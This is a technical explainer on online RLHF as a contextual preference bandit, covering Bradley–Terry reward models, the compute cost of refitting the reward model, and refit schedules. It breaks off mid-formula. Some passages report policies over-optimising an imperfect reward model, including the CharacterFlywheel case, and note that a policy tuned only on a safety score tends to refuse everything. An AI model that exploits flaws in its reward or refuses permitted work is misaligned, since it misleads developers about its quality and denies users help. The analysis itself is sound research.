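# Online RLHF as a contextual preference bandit: the cost of retraining the reward model and how to avoid it

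## Online RLHF as a contextual preference bandit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using a reward based on people's preferences. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text to make the model's answers more helpful and easier to control. People can usually pick the better of two answers, even though nobody has a formula for a good one. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score and then trains the model to score well.

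Online RLHF works in a loop. A language model writes two responses to a prompt, and a human labeller marks the preferred one. The prompt, the two responses and the label together make up a comparison. The developer uses many comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores responses to prompts and is trained to score preferred responses higher. The developer then adjusts the language model with a reinforcement learning algorithm until its responses score higher. The language model is called the policy, meaning the rule that produces responses to prompts.

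In offline RLHF, all the comparisons come from a dataset that exists before training starts. In online RLHF, people compare responses from the current model during training, and the developer updates the reward model and the policy in turn. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, describe weekly updates at Anthropic and in Meta's Llama 2 project, with crowdworkers judging each new model. Each round adds to the dataset, so refitting the reward model to all of it takes more and more computation. We need a mathematical version of this loop to say exactly what an update that requires less computation would have to achieve.

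### Why a fixed dataset falls short

A reward model is reliable mainly on responses that resemble its training data. Policy optimisation moves the language model away from those responses, towards whatever the reward model scores highly. At first, the true quality of the responses (the true reward) rises along with the score. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which the true reward then started to fall as optimisation continued. This is usually called over-optimisation.

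Training can move a policy very far from its starting model. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, cite a training run at Anthropic in which the tuned model gave its responses, on average, more than exp(25) (about 72 billion) times the probability that the starting model gave them. They also compared two of Google's small open models, using the 7-billion-parameter Gemma to write responses for training the 2-billion-parameter one. The average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, was 456.4; for identical models it would be zero. These are only two cases, but the cause is general. The probability of a response is a product over all its words, so small differences per word multiply into huge ones over a long answer.

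More data of the same kind does not always help. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four actions in which a policy that maximizes the fitted reward has an expected reward at least 0.1 below the best policy's, for every dataset size above one. On the same problem, a pessimistic policy, which lowers the estimated reward of actions with little data, has a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons. But the guarantee for pessimism depends on how well the data cover the actions the best policy would take. Given the divergences above, Ye and colleagues think a dataset collected in advance is unlikely to cover those actions well enough for a language model. Online RLHF avoids this problem by sampling new responses from the policy as it changes.

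### The loop in bandit terms

A bandit problem is a repeated one-step decision. In each round, a learner picks an action and sees only that action's outcome. In a contextual bandit, the learner first sees some relevant information, called the context. In a contextual preference bandit, which many authors call a contextual dueling bandit, the learner sees a context, picks two actions and finds out only which one won. Each part of online RLHF corresponds to a part of this problem.

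| Online RLHF | Bandit problem | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Context | x |
| Two responses | Two actions | a, a′ |
| Labeller's choice | Feedback | y = 1 if a wins, y = 0 if a′ wins |
| Language model | Policy | π |
| True quality of a response | Hidden reward | r(x, a) |

Theorists usually count one comparison per round. In practice a round is a large batch, because updating a language model is expensive.

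The formulation is older than RLHF for language models. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) describes a bandit whose learner receives only noisy comparisons between two options. Such feedback suits qualities that have no natural scale, such as the taste of food or the perceived quality of search results, both examples from the 2012 journal version. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) adds context and drops the assumption that a single option beats all the others, because a population's preferences can be cyclic even when each member's preferences are consistent. Its goal is a randomised policy that has at least an even chance of winning a comparison with any other policy.

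In 2021 Saha, in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, instead assumed more structure, namely that every item has a hidden score that is linear in its features. A learner can then handle infinitely many items, because comparing two of them also gives information about the rest. Language models need an assumption like this because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Zhu and colleagues applied the linear version to RLHF with a fixed dataset, and Xiong and colleagues analysed it with fresh batches of comparisons. Most of this work is about how many comparisons a learner needs. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, also study how much computation each new comparison requires, and the definitions below follow theirs.

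### From hidden rewards to labels

The learner never observes r(x, a), so it needs a rule that connects rewards to labels. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y = 1 | x, a, a′) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, a′))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′))

Here σ(w) = 1/(1 + exp(−w)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Suppose one response has a reward of 2.0 and the other 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 1/(1 + 0.449) ≈ 0.69, so labellers choose the response with the higher reward about 69% of the time. This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 95% when they differ by 3.

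The formula depends only on differences between rewards. As Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change the probability of any label. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore cannot show whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another.

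The model also assumes that preferences are transitive, so if labellers favour A over B and B over C, they must favour A over C. Ye and colleagues doubt that people behave this way, and mention that fitted Bradley–Terry models predict only around 70% of labels. That figure is weak evidence because the labels themselves are noisy. In the example above, even the true reward function would predict only 69% of them. Their own experiment is stronger evidence. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a model that predicts the winner of a pair directly, using the same starting model and data for both. On reasoning questions, the direct model reached 80.7% accuracy against 74.2% when both started from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and 94.8% against 87.8% when both started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. On chat and safety questions, the two were within two percentage points of each other.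 The Bradley–Terry assumption therefore reduces accuracy in at least some domains, but it allows a simple loss function.

The next assumption is that the reward is linear:

r(x, a) = φ(x, a)·θ

The feature vector φ(x, a) is a list of d numbers that describes the prompt and response together. It is the output of a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed; for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, d is 4,096. The learner only has to estimate θ, the weights of a new last layer. If z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′) is the feature difference, the probability that a is preferred to a′ is σ(z·θ), and each comparison can be represented by the pair (z, y).

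For example, suppose there are two features, with φ(x, a) = (0.9, 0.2), φ(x, a′) = (0.3, 0.6) and θ = (2, 1). The rewards are 2.0 and 1.2, as before. The feature difference is z = (0.6, −0.4), and z·θ = 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8.

To fit θ, the learner penalises each candidate value for the labels that it makes improbable. The penalty for one comparison is the logistic loss:

ℓ(θ) = −y log σ(z·θ) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z·θ))

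When z·θ = 0.8, the loss is 0.37 if the favoured response wins and 1.17 if it loses. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ with the smallest total loss over all comparisons so far. The loss is convex in θ, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, but the estimate has no closed-form formula.

### How hard the labels are to learn from

Some comparisons give very little information about the size of the reward difference w between two responses. Labellers choose the better response 99.3% of the time when w = 5 and 99.8% of the time when w = 6, so telling those two cases apart takes a great many labels. This is because the slope of the logistic function, σ(w)(1 − σ(w)), is 0.25 at w = 0 and shrinks towards zero as the preference becomes certain.

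The non-linearity coefficient κ records the worst case. It is the largest value of 1/[σ(w)(1 − σ(w))] over all reward differences w = z·θ that the problem allows. Multiplying out gives

1/[σ(w)(1 − σ(w))] = 2 + exp(w) + exp(−w)

Now let L be an upper bound on the length of every feature vector and B an upper bound on the length of θ. The difference of two feature vectors has length at most 2L, so w lies between −2BL and 2BL, and

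κ ≤ 2 + exp(2BL) + exp(−2BL)

The bound is 9.5 for BL = 1, 57 for BL = 2, and just over 22,000 for BL = 5. Because κ multiplies the error in many guarantees, a method whose error grows with √κ has a large theoretical advantage over one whose error grows with κ. The practical advantage is less clear, since κ describes the most lopsided pair that the bounds permit. At the reward difference of 0.8, the inverse slope is only 4.7.

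The symbol κ means different things in different papers. Saha uses it for the smallest slope, which is the reciprocal of κ as defined here, and Chen and colleagues use it in their monograph for an unrelated ratio between two policies.

### Measuring success

Let π⋆ be the best policy, the one that always picks the response with the highest true reward. The sub-optimality gap of a policy π is the expected reward that π loses against it, averaged over prompts x from some distribution:

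SubOpt(π) = E[r(x, π⋆(x)) − r(x, π(x))]

The gap grades the final policy and ignores whatever happened on the way. Regret counts every one of the T rounds:

Regret(T) = Σₜ [r(xₜ, π⋆(xₜ)) − ½(r(xₜ, aₜ) + r(xₜ, a′ₜ))]

If the best available reward is 2.0 and the learner shows responses worth 2.0 and 1.2, the round adds 0.4 to the regret. Both formulas subtract rewards for the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant that Bradley–Terry does not determine cancels out.

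Averaging regret over both responses is stricter than counting it for only one, as some papers do, which leaves the learner free to use the other for experiments. Li and colleagues count both because a user has to read both. Avoiding regret then conflicts with learning about θ, because a learner with no regret would have to show the best response twice. When that response is unique, z is zero and the label carries no information about θ.

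Li and colleagues distinguish three settings, which differ in who chooses the prompts and responses. In passive data collection, the learner chooses neither. In active data collection, the learner chooses the prompt and both responses for the labeller to compare. In deployment-time adaptation, users provide the prompts and the learner chooses the two responses to show them. Performance is measured by the sub-optimality gap in passive and active collection, where the goal is a good final policy, and by regret in deployment.

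### What the bandit view leaves out

The bandit model assumes that the learner's choice does not affect the next context, but in a conversation a reply shapes what the user writes next. Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to such multi-step problems by having the labeller compare two whole sequences of steps. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies to the summed rewards, and z becomes the sum of the feature differences over the steps. Much of the mathematics carries over, provided that labellers can judge entire sequences.

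Li and colleagues also omit the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which practitioners nearly always include. Xiong and colleagues make this penalty central to their formulation. Their policy maximises expected reward minus η times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀, where η sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy reweights the starting model, giving each response a probability proportional to π₀(a | x)·exp(r(x, a)/η). Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the single top-scoring response, which is dangerous when the reward is imperfect. For instance, a policy that maximises only a "safety" score tends to refuse to answer at all. The penalty changes which policy is best and, in online RLHF, which responses the next comparisons will cover. It does not change how the reward model is fitted to a given set of comparisons, because it does not appear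 in the logistic loss.

The assumption of fixed features matters more for the resources each update requires. Zhu and colleagues state in a footnote that they hold φ fixed for simplicity, whereas the developers of InstructGPT could train φ along with the last layer. Once φ changes, the same two responses yield a different z, and a learner that has discarded the original text cannot compute the new z.

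## What retraining on all the data costs

The most direct way to keep a reward model current is to refit it from scratch by maximum likelihood after each round, using all the comparisons collected so far. Li and colleagues consider the computation this takes prohibitive in long-running online RLHF. Their calculation is for a linear reward model with fixed features, refitted after every comparison. Developers of large language models usually train the whole network, and do so after large batches of comparisons, which changes both how much computation retraining takes and whether that amount matters.

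### Why a refit needs the old comparisons

In some problems a learner can throw old data away. Suppose that labellers reported the reward difference as a number y, and that the learner fitted θ by least squares. The best θ would then solve a set of linear equations:

(Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ) θ = Σ yᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢzᵢᵀ is a d × d table containing the product of every pair of entries of zᵢ. Both sums are running totals, so when a comparison arrives, the learner adds one term to each, solves the equations again and deletes the comparison. The work per update doesn't grow with the number of comparisons already seen.

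The logistic loss does not allow this. Its gradient for one comparison is (σ(z·θ) − y)z, and setting the sum of the gradients to zero gives

Σ σ(zᵢ·θ) zᵢ = Σ yᵢzᵢ

The right-hand side is still a running total. On the left, each term depends on θ through σ, so changing θ changes every term, and the learner needs every zᵢ to recompute the sum. The equation also can't be rearranged to isolate θ, because θ appears inside t different logistic functions. An optimiser therefore has to approach the solution in steps, each of which goes through the whole dataset.

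### The cost of one refit

If the optimiser is gradient descent, each step computes the gradient of the loss for each of the t comparisons, adds the gradients up and moves θ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Near the solution, every step shrinks the remaining error by at least some constant factor. If that factor is two, 10 steps shrink the error about a thousandfold and 20 steps about a millionfold. Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes O(log(1/ε)) steps, where O(·) means "at most a constant times". The constant depends on the data. Progress is slow in directions that few comparisons have tested, or where the labels are nearly certain, because the loss is almost flat there.

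The labels are noisy, so even the exact solution misses the true θ by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√t. If ε stayed fixed while the dataset grew, the optimiser's error would eventually exceed this statistical error, and further comparisons would no longer help. Li and colleagues use ε = 1/t, which shrinks faster than 1/√t. The optimiser then takes O(log t) steps, each of which processes t comparisons, so the refit at iteration t takes O(t log t) time. It also takes O(t) storage, because the learner has to keep every comparison for the next refit. (The work per gradient is proportional to d as well, but d does not grow with t.)

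### From one refit to many

Apart from the logarithm, the cost of a single refit grows linearly with t. The total over T iterations grows quadratically:

1·log 1 + 2·log 2 + … + T·log T ≈ ½T² log T

The total computation over all refits is O(T² log T). If a deployment lasts twice as long, its last refit takes about twice as much computation, and all its refits together take about four times as much. Storage does not add up across refits, because they all use the same stored dataset.

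The table below counts how many times the optimiser computes the gradient for one comparison, assuming that each step halves the error.

| Comparisons (T) | Gradients in the last refit | Gradients in all T refits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 4.6 million |
| 10,000 | 133,000 | 628 million |
| 100,000 | 1.7 million | 79 billion |

A learner that fits the reward model once, after all the data is collected, takes O(T log T) time. This averages O(log T) per comparison, or about 10, 13 and 17 gradients in the three rows. Li and colleagues give this average for the offline method of Zhu and colleagues. In passive data collection, constant-time updates therefore save only a logarithmic factor if nobody needs the reward model before the end. In active collection and in deployment, the learner uses its current estimate to choose the next prompt or the next two responses, so it cannot wait until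 the end to fit the model. The earlier methods that Li and colleagues compare theirs with in those two settings take O(t log t) time at iteration t.

### Rounds and neural reward models

Unlike this derivation, large language model projects collect comparisons in rounds of many thousands and train the reward model for a fixed number of epochs (passes over the data) instead of to a set accuracy. Fixing the number of epochs removes the factor log t. *Llama 2* (2023) reports training its reward models for one epoch because longer training led to overfitting, where the model fits its training labels better and new ones worse. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports the same problem and also uses one epoch. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a more recent reward model trained for three epochs on 436,000 preference samples.

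Suppose that each round adds n comparisons. The refit after round k processes kn of them in each epoch, so K rounds process

n + 2n + … + Kn = nK(K + 1)/2

comparisons per epoch. Training on each comparison only in the round that produced it would process nK. The ratio is (K + 1)/2, whatever the size of the rounds. With 14 equal rounds, the refits process 105n comparisons instead of 14n, which is 7.5 times the work.

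The growth is quadratic in K only if n stays the same. For a fixed total of N comparisons, the refits process N(K + 1)/2 comparisons, which grows linearly with the number of rounds. If N is one million, the refits process 3 million comparisons over five rounds and 50.5 million over 100 rounds. Refitting after every comparison is the extreme case, K = N.

In practice, rounds are rarely the same size. Meta collected the Llama 2 preference data in 14 weekly batches, which grew as the company hired more labellers and they became more practised. The last column shows how much data a refit on everything collected so far would have processed each week.

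| Week | New comparisons | All comparisons so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 |
| 2 | 17,072 | 22,633 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 52,779 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 138,360 |
| 6 | 57,746 | 196,106 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 375,729 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 502,964 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 776,561 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 957,854 |
| 13 | 210,881 | 1,168,735 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 |
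| Sum | 1,418,091 | 6,624,545 |

Fourteen refits would have processed 6.6 million comparisons, 4.67 times the size of the dataset. The ratio is well below the 7.5 that equal batches would give because the early batches, which the refits repeat most often, were small. The last three weeks supplied 45% of the data. Later comparisons were also longer. A prompt with its earlier conversation and one response averaged 547 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first week and 1,008 in the last. The ratio is therefore lower, at 4.2, when measured in tokens, which track the amount of computation more closely.

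These figures assume a refit every week, which probably overstates how often Meta retrained. Meta names only five versions of the tuned model, V1 to V5. Five refits, after weeks 3, 6, 9, 12 and 14, would have processed 2.2 times the dataset. But the table omits some of the work in each refit. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and mixed in comparisons drawn from about 1.5 million in public datasets.

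### Storing the comparisons

A developer can store old comparisons as text or, if the features are fixed, as feature differences. In the Llama 2 data, the average comparison has about 560 tokens of conversation before the response and two responses of about 234 tokens each. At four bytes per token, a typical figure for English, each comparison takes up around 4 kilobytes (KB), and all 1.4 million take up about 6 gigabytes (GB).

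A feature difference of 4,096 numbers takes up 16 KB at four bytes per number, so the same dataset needs 23 GB. Storing features instead of text takes about four times as much space and prevents the developer from computing different features later. Either version fits on an ordinary laptop. Deleting the comparisons would not save all of this space, because a one-pass learner must store a summary of past curvature in their place.

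Caching the features saves computation. Computing the feature vectors for one comparison means running about 1,600 tokens through the language model, which takes about 26 trillion operations for an 8-billion-parameter model by the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token. Computing the gradient from a cached feature difference takes about 16,000. Any update rule requires computing the features once per comparison, so with caching, only the gradient computation grows quadratically.

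An H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, can sustain perhaps 400 trillion operations per second and read about three trillion bytes per second from its memory. At these rates, reading the cached features takes longer than the arithmetic on them. Even so, if each optimiser step halves the error, refitting after every comparison takes less time than computing the features until there are around a million comparisons.

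Measured times are also short. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports 12,000 reward-model experiments on cached features that took 6,000 CPU core-hours in total, an average of half an hour on one core each, without a GPU. The O(t log t) derivation is therefore exact in a setting where refits stay fast for a long time. Refits take much more compute when the whole network is trained, because each refit makes the cached features out of date, and the next one has to run every old comparison forwards and backwards through the network again.

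### Reward-model training as a share of the budget

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the whole repeated loop of labelling, reward-model training and policy training expensive and time-consuming. A cheaper refit saves money only on the reward-model training. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues divide the costs of a reward model into building and labelling the data, training, scoring responses and long-term maintenance.

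*HelpSteer2-Preference* directly measures the compute used to train 70-billion-parameter models, in hours on a machine with eight H100s or the equivalent.

| Training run | Machine-hours |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 8 |
| Policy, with PPO | 50 |
| Policy, with REINFORCE | 64 |

Training the reward model accounts for 14% of the combined machine-hours when the reinforcement learning algorithm is PPO and 11% when it is REINFORCE. The project's best reward model started from an earlier one, of a type that took another 24 machine-hours to train. Including those hours raises the shares to 39% and 33%, although a developer could reuse the same starting model in every round.

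This was a single round, with at most about 10,000 comparisons. Suppose that a developer repeats it with the same amount of new data each time, and that training the policy with REINFORCE always takes 64 machine-hours. Refitting the reward model on all the data then takes 8k machine-hours in round k, which equals the policy training time by round 8. Over 14 rounds, the refits take 840 machine-hours and the policy training takes 896. Processing each comparison only once would reduce the 840 to 112 and the total by 42%. This probably overstates the saving, because some of the original 8 machine-hours must have been spent loading the model and saving checkpoints, which takes no longer with more data.

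The Llama 2 figures also suggest that a late refit can add substantially to training time. PPO training ran for 200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each for the 70-billion-parameter model, so it took 18 to 37 hours to process at most 205,000 responses. One epoch of reward-model training over the 1.4 million comparisons covers 2.8 million responses in about 2,770 steps, and would take as long as the longest PPO run if each step took 48 seconds. A reward-model step should be much faster than a PPO iteration on the same hardware, because PPO has to generate its responses one token at a time before it can learn from them, but the epoch has many more steps than the PPO run has iterations.

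Scoring responses with the reward model also costs money, and changing how the model is refit doesn't reduce that cost. For Llama 3, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 responses to each prompt and used the reward model to pick the best, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Some newer reward models are slower to run because they are language models that write out a judgement. *RRC* (2026) used eight GPUs to host copies of such a model, which scored responses during policy training.

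Labels are usually the other large expense. Their price varies, but the time involved can be compared. A Llama 2 labeller had to write the prompt and read two responses of about 175 words each, and the reading alone takes a minute and a half at normal speed. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. If Meta had refitted a 70-billion-parameter reward model every week, the work beyond a single pass over the data would have taken some 2,100 hours on one H100 at the speed assumed above, or about 5 seconds of GPU time for each of the 1.4 million comparisons.

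That estimate assumes an efficient training run. The run in *HelpSteer2-Preference* took at least 23 GPU-seconds per comparison for a single pass. At that rate, the additional passes would take about 85 GPU-seconds per comparison, nearly as long as the labeller spends reading. The lower figure is the better guide for a dataset of this size, because fixed overheads take up a large share of the time in a small run. Weekly refits would therefore have added little to the cost of human labels.

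When a model supplies the labels, each label takes one forward pass per response, so the compute for repeated refits is no longer small compared with the compute for labelling. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for example, used a much larger reward model in place of human labellers.

### When refits become the main cost

Retraining the reward model is a minor expense in a project that collects human labels in a few large rounds. It becomes a serious expense when feedback arrives continuously and the developer wants to use it quickly.

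Chatbot Arena, a website where users chat with two language models and vote for the better one, gives an idea of the volume. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day and about 240,000 in the first nine months or so. The site uses the votes to rank models, but suppose a developer used 1,500 such votes a day to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Suppose also that each comparison has 1,600 tokens, each refit is one epoch over all the votes so far, and an H100 runs at the speed assumed above. After a year there are 547,500 comparisons, and the total bill depends on how often the developer refits.

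| Refit | Refits in a year | Work relative to one pass | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1 | 1 | 29 |
| Every month | 12 | 6.5 | 190 |
| Every week | 52 | 26.5 | 770 |
| Every day | 365 | 183 | 5,300 |
| Every 100 votes | 5,475 | 2,738 | 80,000 |
| Every vote | 547,500 | 273,750 | 8 million |

Almost anyone who can train such a model has enough compute for monthly or weekly refits. Daily refits would keep one GPU busy for more than half the year, and by the end of the year a single GPU could no longer finish one refit before the next was due. Refitting after every 100 votes would occupy nine GPUs all year, and refitting after every vote would occupy more than 900. Training on each vote only once would take 29 GPU-hours under any of these schedules, plus the overhead of the more frequent updates.

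The length of the deployment matters as much as the interval between refits. If data keeps arriving at the same rate, daily refits would use about three times as much compute in the second year as in the first, because each one would include all the first year's data as well as the data collected since.

Li and colleagues also recommend constant-time updates for edge devices, meaning phones and other hardware with little memory and computing power. The case for this is weaker if the device serves one person. Someone who makes 20 comparisons a day produces 7,300 in a year, whose cached features take up 120 megabytes. Refitting a linear reward model to them takes between one and two billion operations if each step halves the error, and a phone can do that in about a second. The phone could not retrain an 8-billion-parameter network even once a year. Constant-time updates help between these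 extremes, on devices that have very little memory or that receive feedback from many people.

### How often developers refit

The early large projects retrained the reward model on all the data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the procedure at Anthropic. Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could, used it to collect new comparisons from crowdworkers, mixed these with the existing data, and trained new reward models and then new policies. They stress that they trained a new model in each iteration instead of continuing to train the old one.

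Bai and colleagues also tested whether the new data helped because of its quality or its quantity. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from their original dataset and another on the same number, split evenly among original comparisons, comparisons of responses selected by an earlier reward model, and comparisons from online rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. The benefit of a new round therefore does not depend on a larger dataset, although in regular use Bai and colleagues let it grow.

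The Llama 2 developers trained their final helpfulness reward model on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data. Keeping the old batches made sense because accuracy was still rising with the amount of data when collection ended. For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds. In each round, the developers trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time, except pairs whose responses were similar in quality. They trained the policy mainly on the latest batches, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on comparisons. If each round added the same amount of data, retraining the reward model every round would mean processing 3.5 times the final dataset in total.

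Developers have published less about recent assistants. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies align their models, counts about 160,000 comparisons in the data that Anthropic released in 2022 and finds no figures for the company's later models.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account, describing Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which learn from their users. The team produced 15 versions of the model between January 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. In each cycle they deployed a model, collected data on it, trained reward models and then trained the next version. Their main reward models started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, not from the previous reward model, and trained on the team's consolidated preference data. If each of the 15 cycles had added the same number of comparisons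 and retrained on all those collected so far, the retraining would have processed eight times as many comparisons as the final dataset contained.

User feedback had a limited role in this system. Trained annotators supplied the comparisons for the main reward models. The team also trained models, most of them with 8 billion parameters, to predict what users would do next, such as continuing the conversation or giving a thumbs up. These signals stayed noisy after heavy filtering, and the team used only two of them, solely to select responses for supervised training. The team considered training on all the traffic infeasible, so it removed near-duplicate prompts and limited any one character to 3% of the conversations.

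Refitting the reward model more often would not have made this product improve much faster, because the schedule depended mainly on the other steps each new version needed: fresh annotation, a full round of policy training and a week-long test on real users. A similar project would keep roughly the same schedule even if refitting took no time or compute.

The Meta team's experience with its twelfth version does favour more frequent rounds. That version won 70.7% of comparisons against its predecessor according to the reward model on user traffic, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing, and the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had moved too far into regions where the reward model was unreliable. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. Smaller steps require more rounds for the same total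 improvement, and when the reward model is retrained on all the data, each round takes more work than the last.

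## Retraining less often or on less data

Refitting the reward model at fixed intervals takes more and more computation because each refit processes more data than the last. A developer can lengthen the intervals as the dataset grows, or keep the schedule and reduce the computation per refit by starting from the previous parameters or leaving out some of the comparisons. All these methods use ordinary reward-model training.

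### Refitting when the dataset has grown

Suppose that a developer refits only when the number of comparisons has grown by a factor c since the last refit. If the latest refit uses all T comparisons, the one before it used T/c, the one before that T/c², and so on. The refits together process

T + T/c + T/c² + … < T·c/(c − 1)

comparisons per epoch. This is less than 2T if the developer waits for the dataset to double, and less than 11T if the developer waits for 10% growth. Both totals grow linearly with T. If the optimiser trains to a set accuracy, the total time is O(T log T), compared with O(T² log T) for refitting after every comparison.

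The drawback is that the model is out of date between refits. Just before a refit, it has been trained on only a fraction 1/c of the data. Its statistical error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so the error can be up to √c times that of a fresh refit. In the table, the first refit takes place at 1,000 comparisons.

| Growth between refits | Refits by 1 million comparisons | Comparisons processed (upper limit) | Data missing before a refit | Extra error before a refit |
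|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73 | 11T | 9% | 5% |
| 25% | 31 | 5T | 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 18 | 3T | 33% | 22% |
| 100% | 10 | 2T | 50% | 41% |

With the Llama 2 batches, a developer who checked each week whether the dataset had doubled since the last refit would have refitted after weeks 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 14. These seven refits would process 1.8 times the final dataset, compared with 4.67 times for weekly refits. But in week 13 the developer would still be using the model from week 10, which was trained on only 55% of the comparisons collected by week 13.

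The savings are larger when feedback arrives continuously. In the example with 1,500 votes a day, daily refits took 5,300 GPU-hours in the first year. Refitting each time the dataset grows by 10% takes at most 320 GPU-hours, and refitting each time it doubles takes at most 58. However, the wait between refits gets longer as the dataset grows. A developer who refits at the end of the first year waits about five weeks for the dataset to grow by another 10%, or a year for it to double.

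A year is far too long if the policy keeps changing. The missing comparisons are the newest ones, which cover the current policy's responses, so the 41% in the table understates the error on those responses, where accuracy matters most. A developer who trains a new policy every month would do better to refit just before each policy run, or to choose a small c.

### Refitting when the information has grown

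Ten thousand votes on familiar kinds of answers may barely change the reward model, while a few hundred on a new kind of answer may change it a lot. Bandit theorists therefore often measure growth with the information matrix

V = λI + Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. The quantity zᵀV⁻¹z measures the squared uncertainty about the reward difference between two responses with feature difference z.

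In 2011 Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, proposed a rule based on the determinant of V, a single number that grows as the data narrow down θ. In the version that *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (2020) describes, the learner updates only when the determinant has doubled. The effect of one new comparison on the determinant is

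det(V + zzᵀ) = det(V)·(1 + zᵀV⁻¹z)

Suppose there are two features, and V has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A comparison with z = (1, 0) adds data in a direction that is already well measured, so it raises the determinant by only 1%. A comparison with z = (0, 1) doubles the determinant and triggers a refit.

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) gives a short proof that such refits are rare. Each refit multiplies the determinant by at least 1 + C, where C = 1 for doubling. The determinant starts at λᵈ and cannot grow faster than the data allow. For feature differences of length at most 1, the number of refits is therefore at most

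d·log(1 + T/(λd)) / log(1 + C)

This limit on the number of refits is O(d log T), which is small when d is small. But with the 4,096 features of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, λ = 1 and a million comparisons, the limit is about 32,500 refits, or one for every 31 comparisons. If new comparisons resemble the old ones, doubling the dataset roughly doubles V and multiplies its determinant by 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, so the determinant doubles whenever the dataset grows by about 0.017%.

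The rule is this strict because it covers the worst case, in which all the new data falls in one direction and a doubled determinant means that the information in that direction has doubled. Refitting at that point ensures that the uncertainty at the last refit is at most √2 times the current uncertainty in any direction. The regret guarantee worsens by about the same factor.

Testing how much the information has grown in each direction gives the same protection with fewer refits. *When Determinants Are Not Enough* (2026), which studies bandits that add noise to V for privacy, derives a rule equivalent to refitting when the information in at least one direction has grown by more than a factor α. Without the noise, this rule never triggers a refit earlier than the determinant rule with the same threshold. If the new comparisons are spread exactly like the old ones and α = 2, it triggers a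 refit only once the dataset has doubled. In practice, growth in some rarely tested direction would probably trigger one sooner.

The paper points out that the direct test takes more computation than the determinant test, because the learner can update a determinant with little computation after each comparison. For a language model the difference hardly matters. With 4,096 features, the direct test can be done with a standard matrix factorisation in about 23 billion operations, less than a thousandth of the work of computing the features for a single comparison.

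Neither test uses the labels, so a developer can run either one on a batch of responses before paying anyone to compare them. With the logistic loss, the developer should multiply each term by the slope of the logistic function at the estimated reward difference, because comparisons with nearly certain outcomes carry little information.

Simulations provide some evidence that adapting the schedule to the data is worthwhile. In *Rarely-switching linear bandits* (2019), a fixed schedule led to higher regret than the adaptive rules, even though it had changed the policy more often by the end of the trial. With only two features, however, the adaptive rules did worse than LinUCB, a standard bandit algorithm.

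### How few refits theory allows

The determinant rule assumes that the reward is linear. For neural reward models, theorists usually treat training as an offline regression routine, which takes a batch of data and returns the reward function that fits it best. Each call is one ordinary refit.

Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020), in *Bypassing the Monster*, showed that O(log T) calls are enough. Their algorithm divides time into epochs, each as long as all the previous ones together, and refits on all the data at the start of each epoch. (These are stretches of time, unlike the training epochs above.) It then usually picks the action with the highest predicted reward, and picks each of the others with probability

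1/(K + γ·gap)

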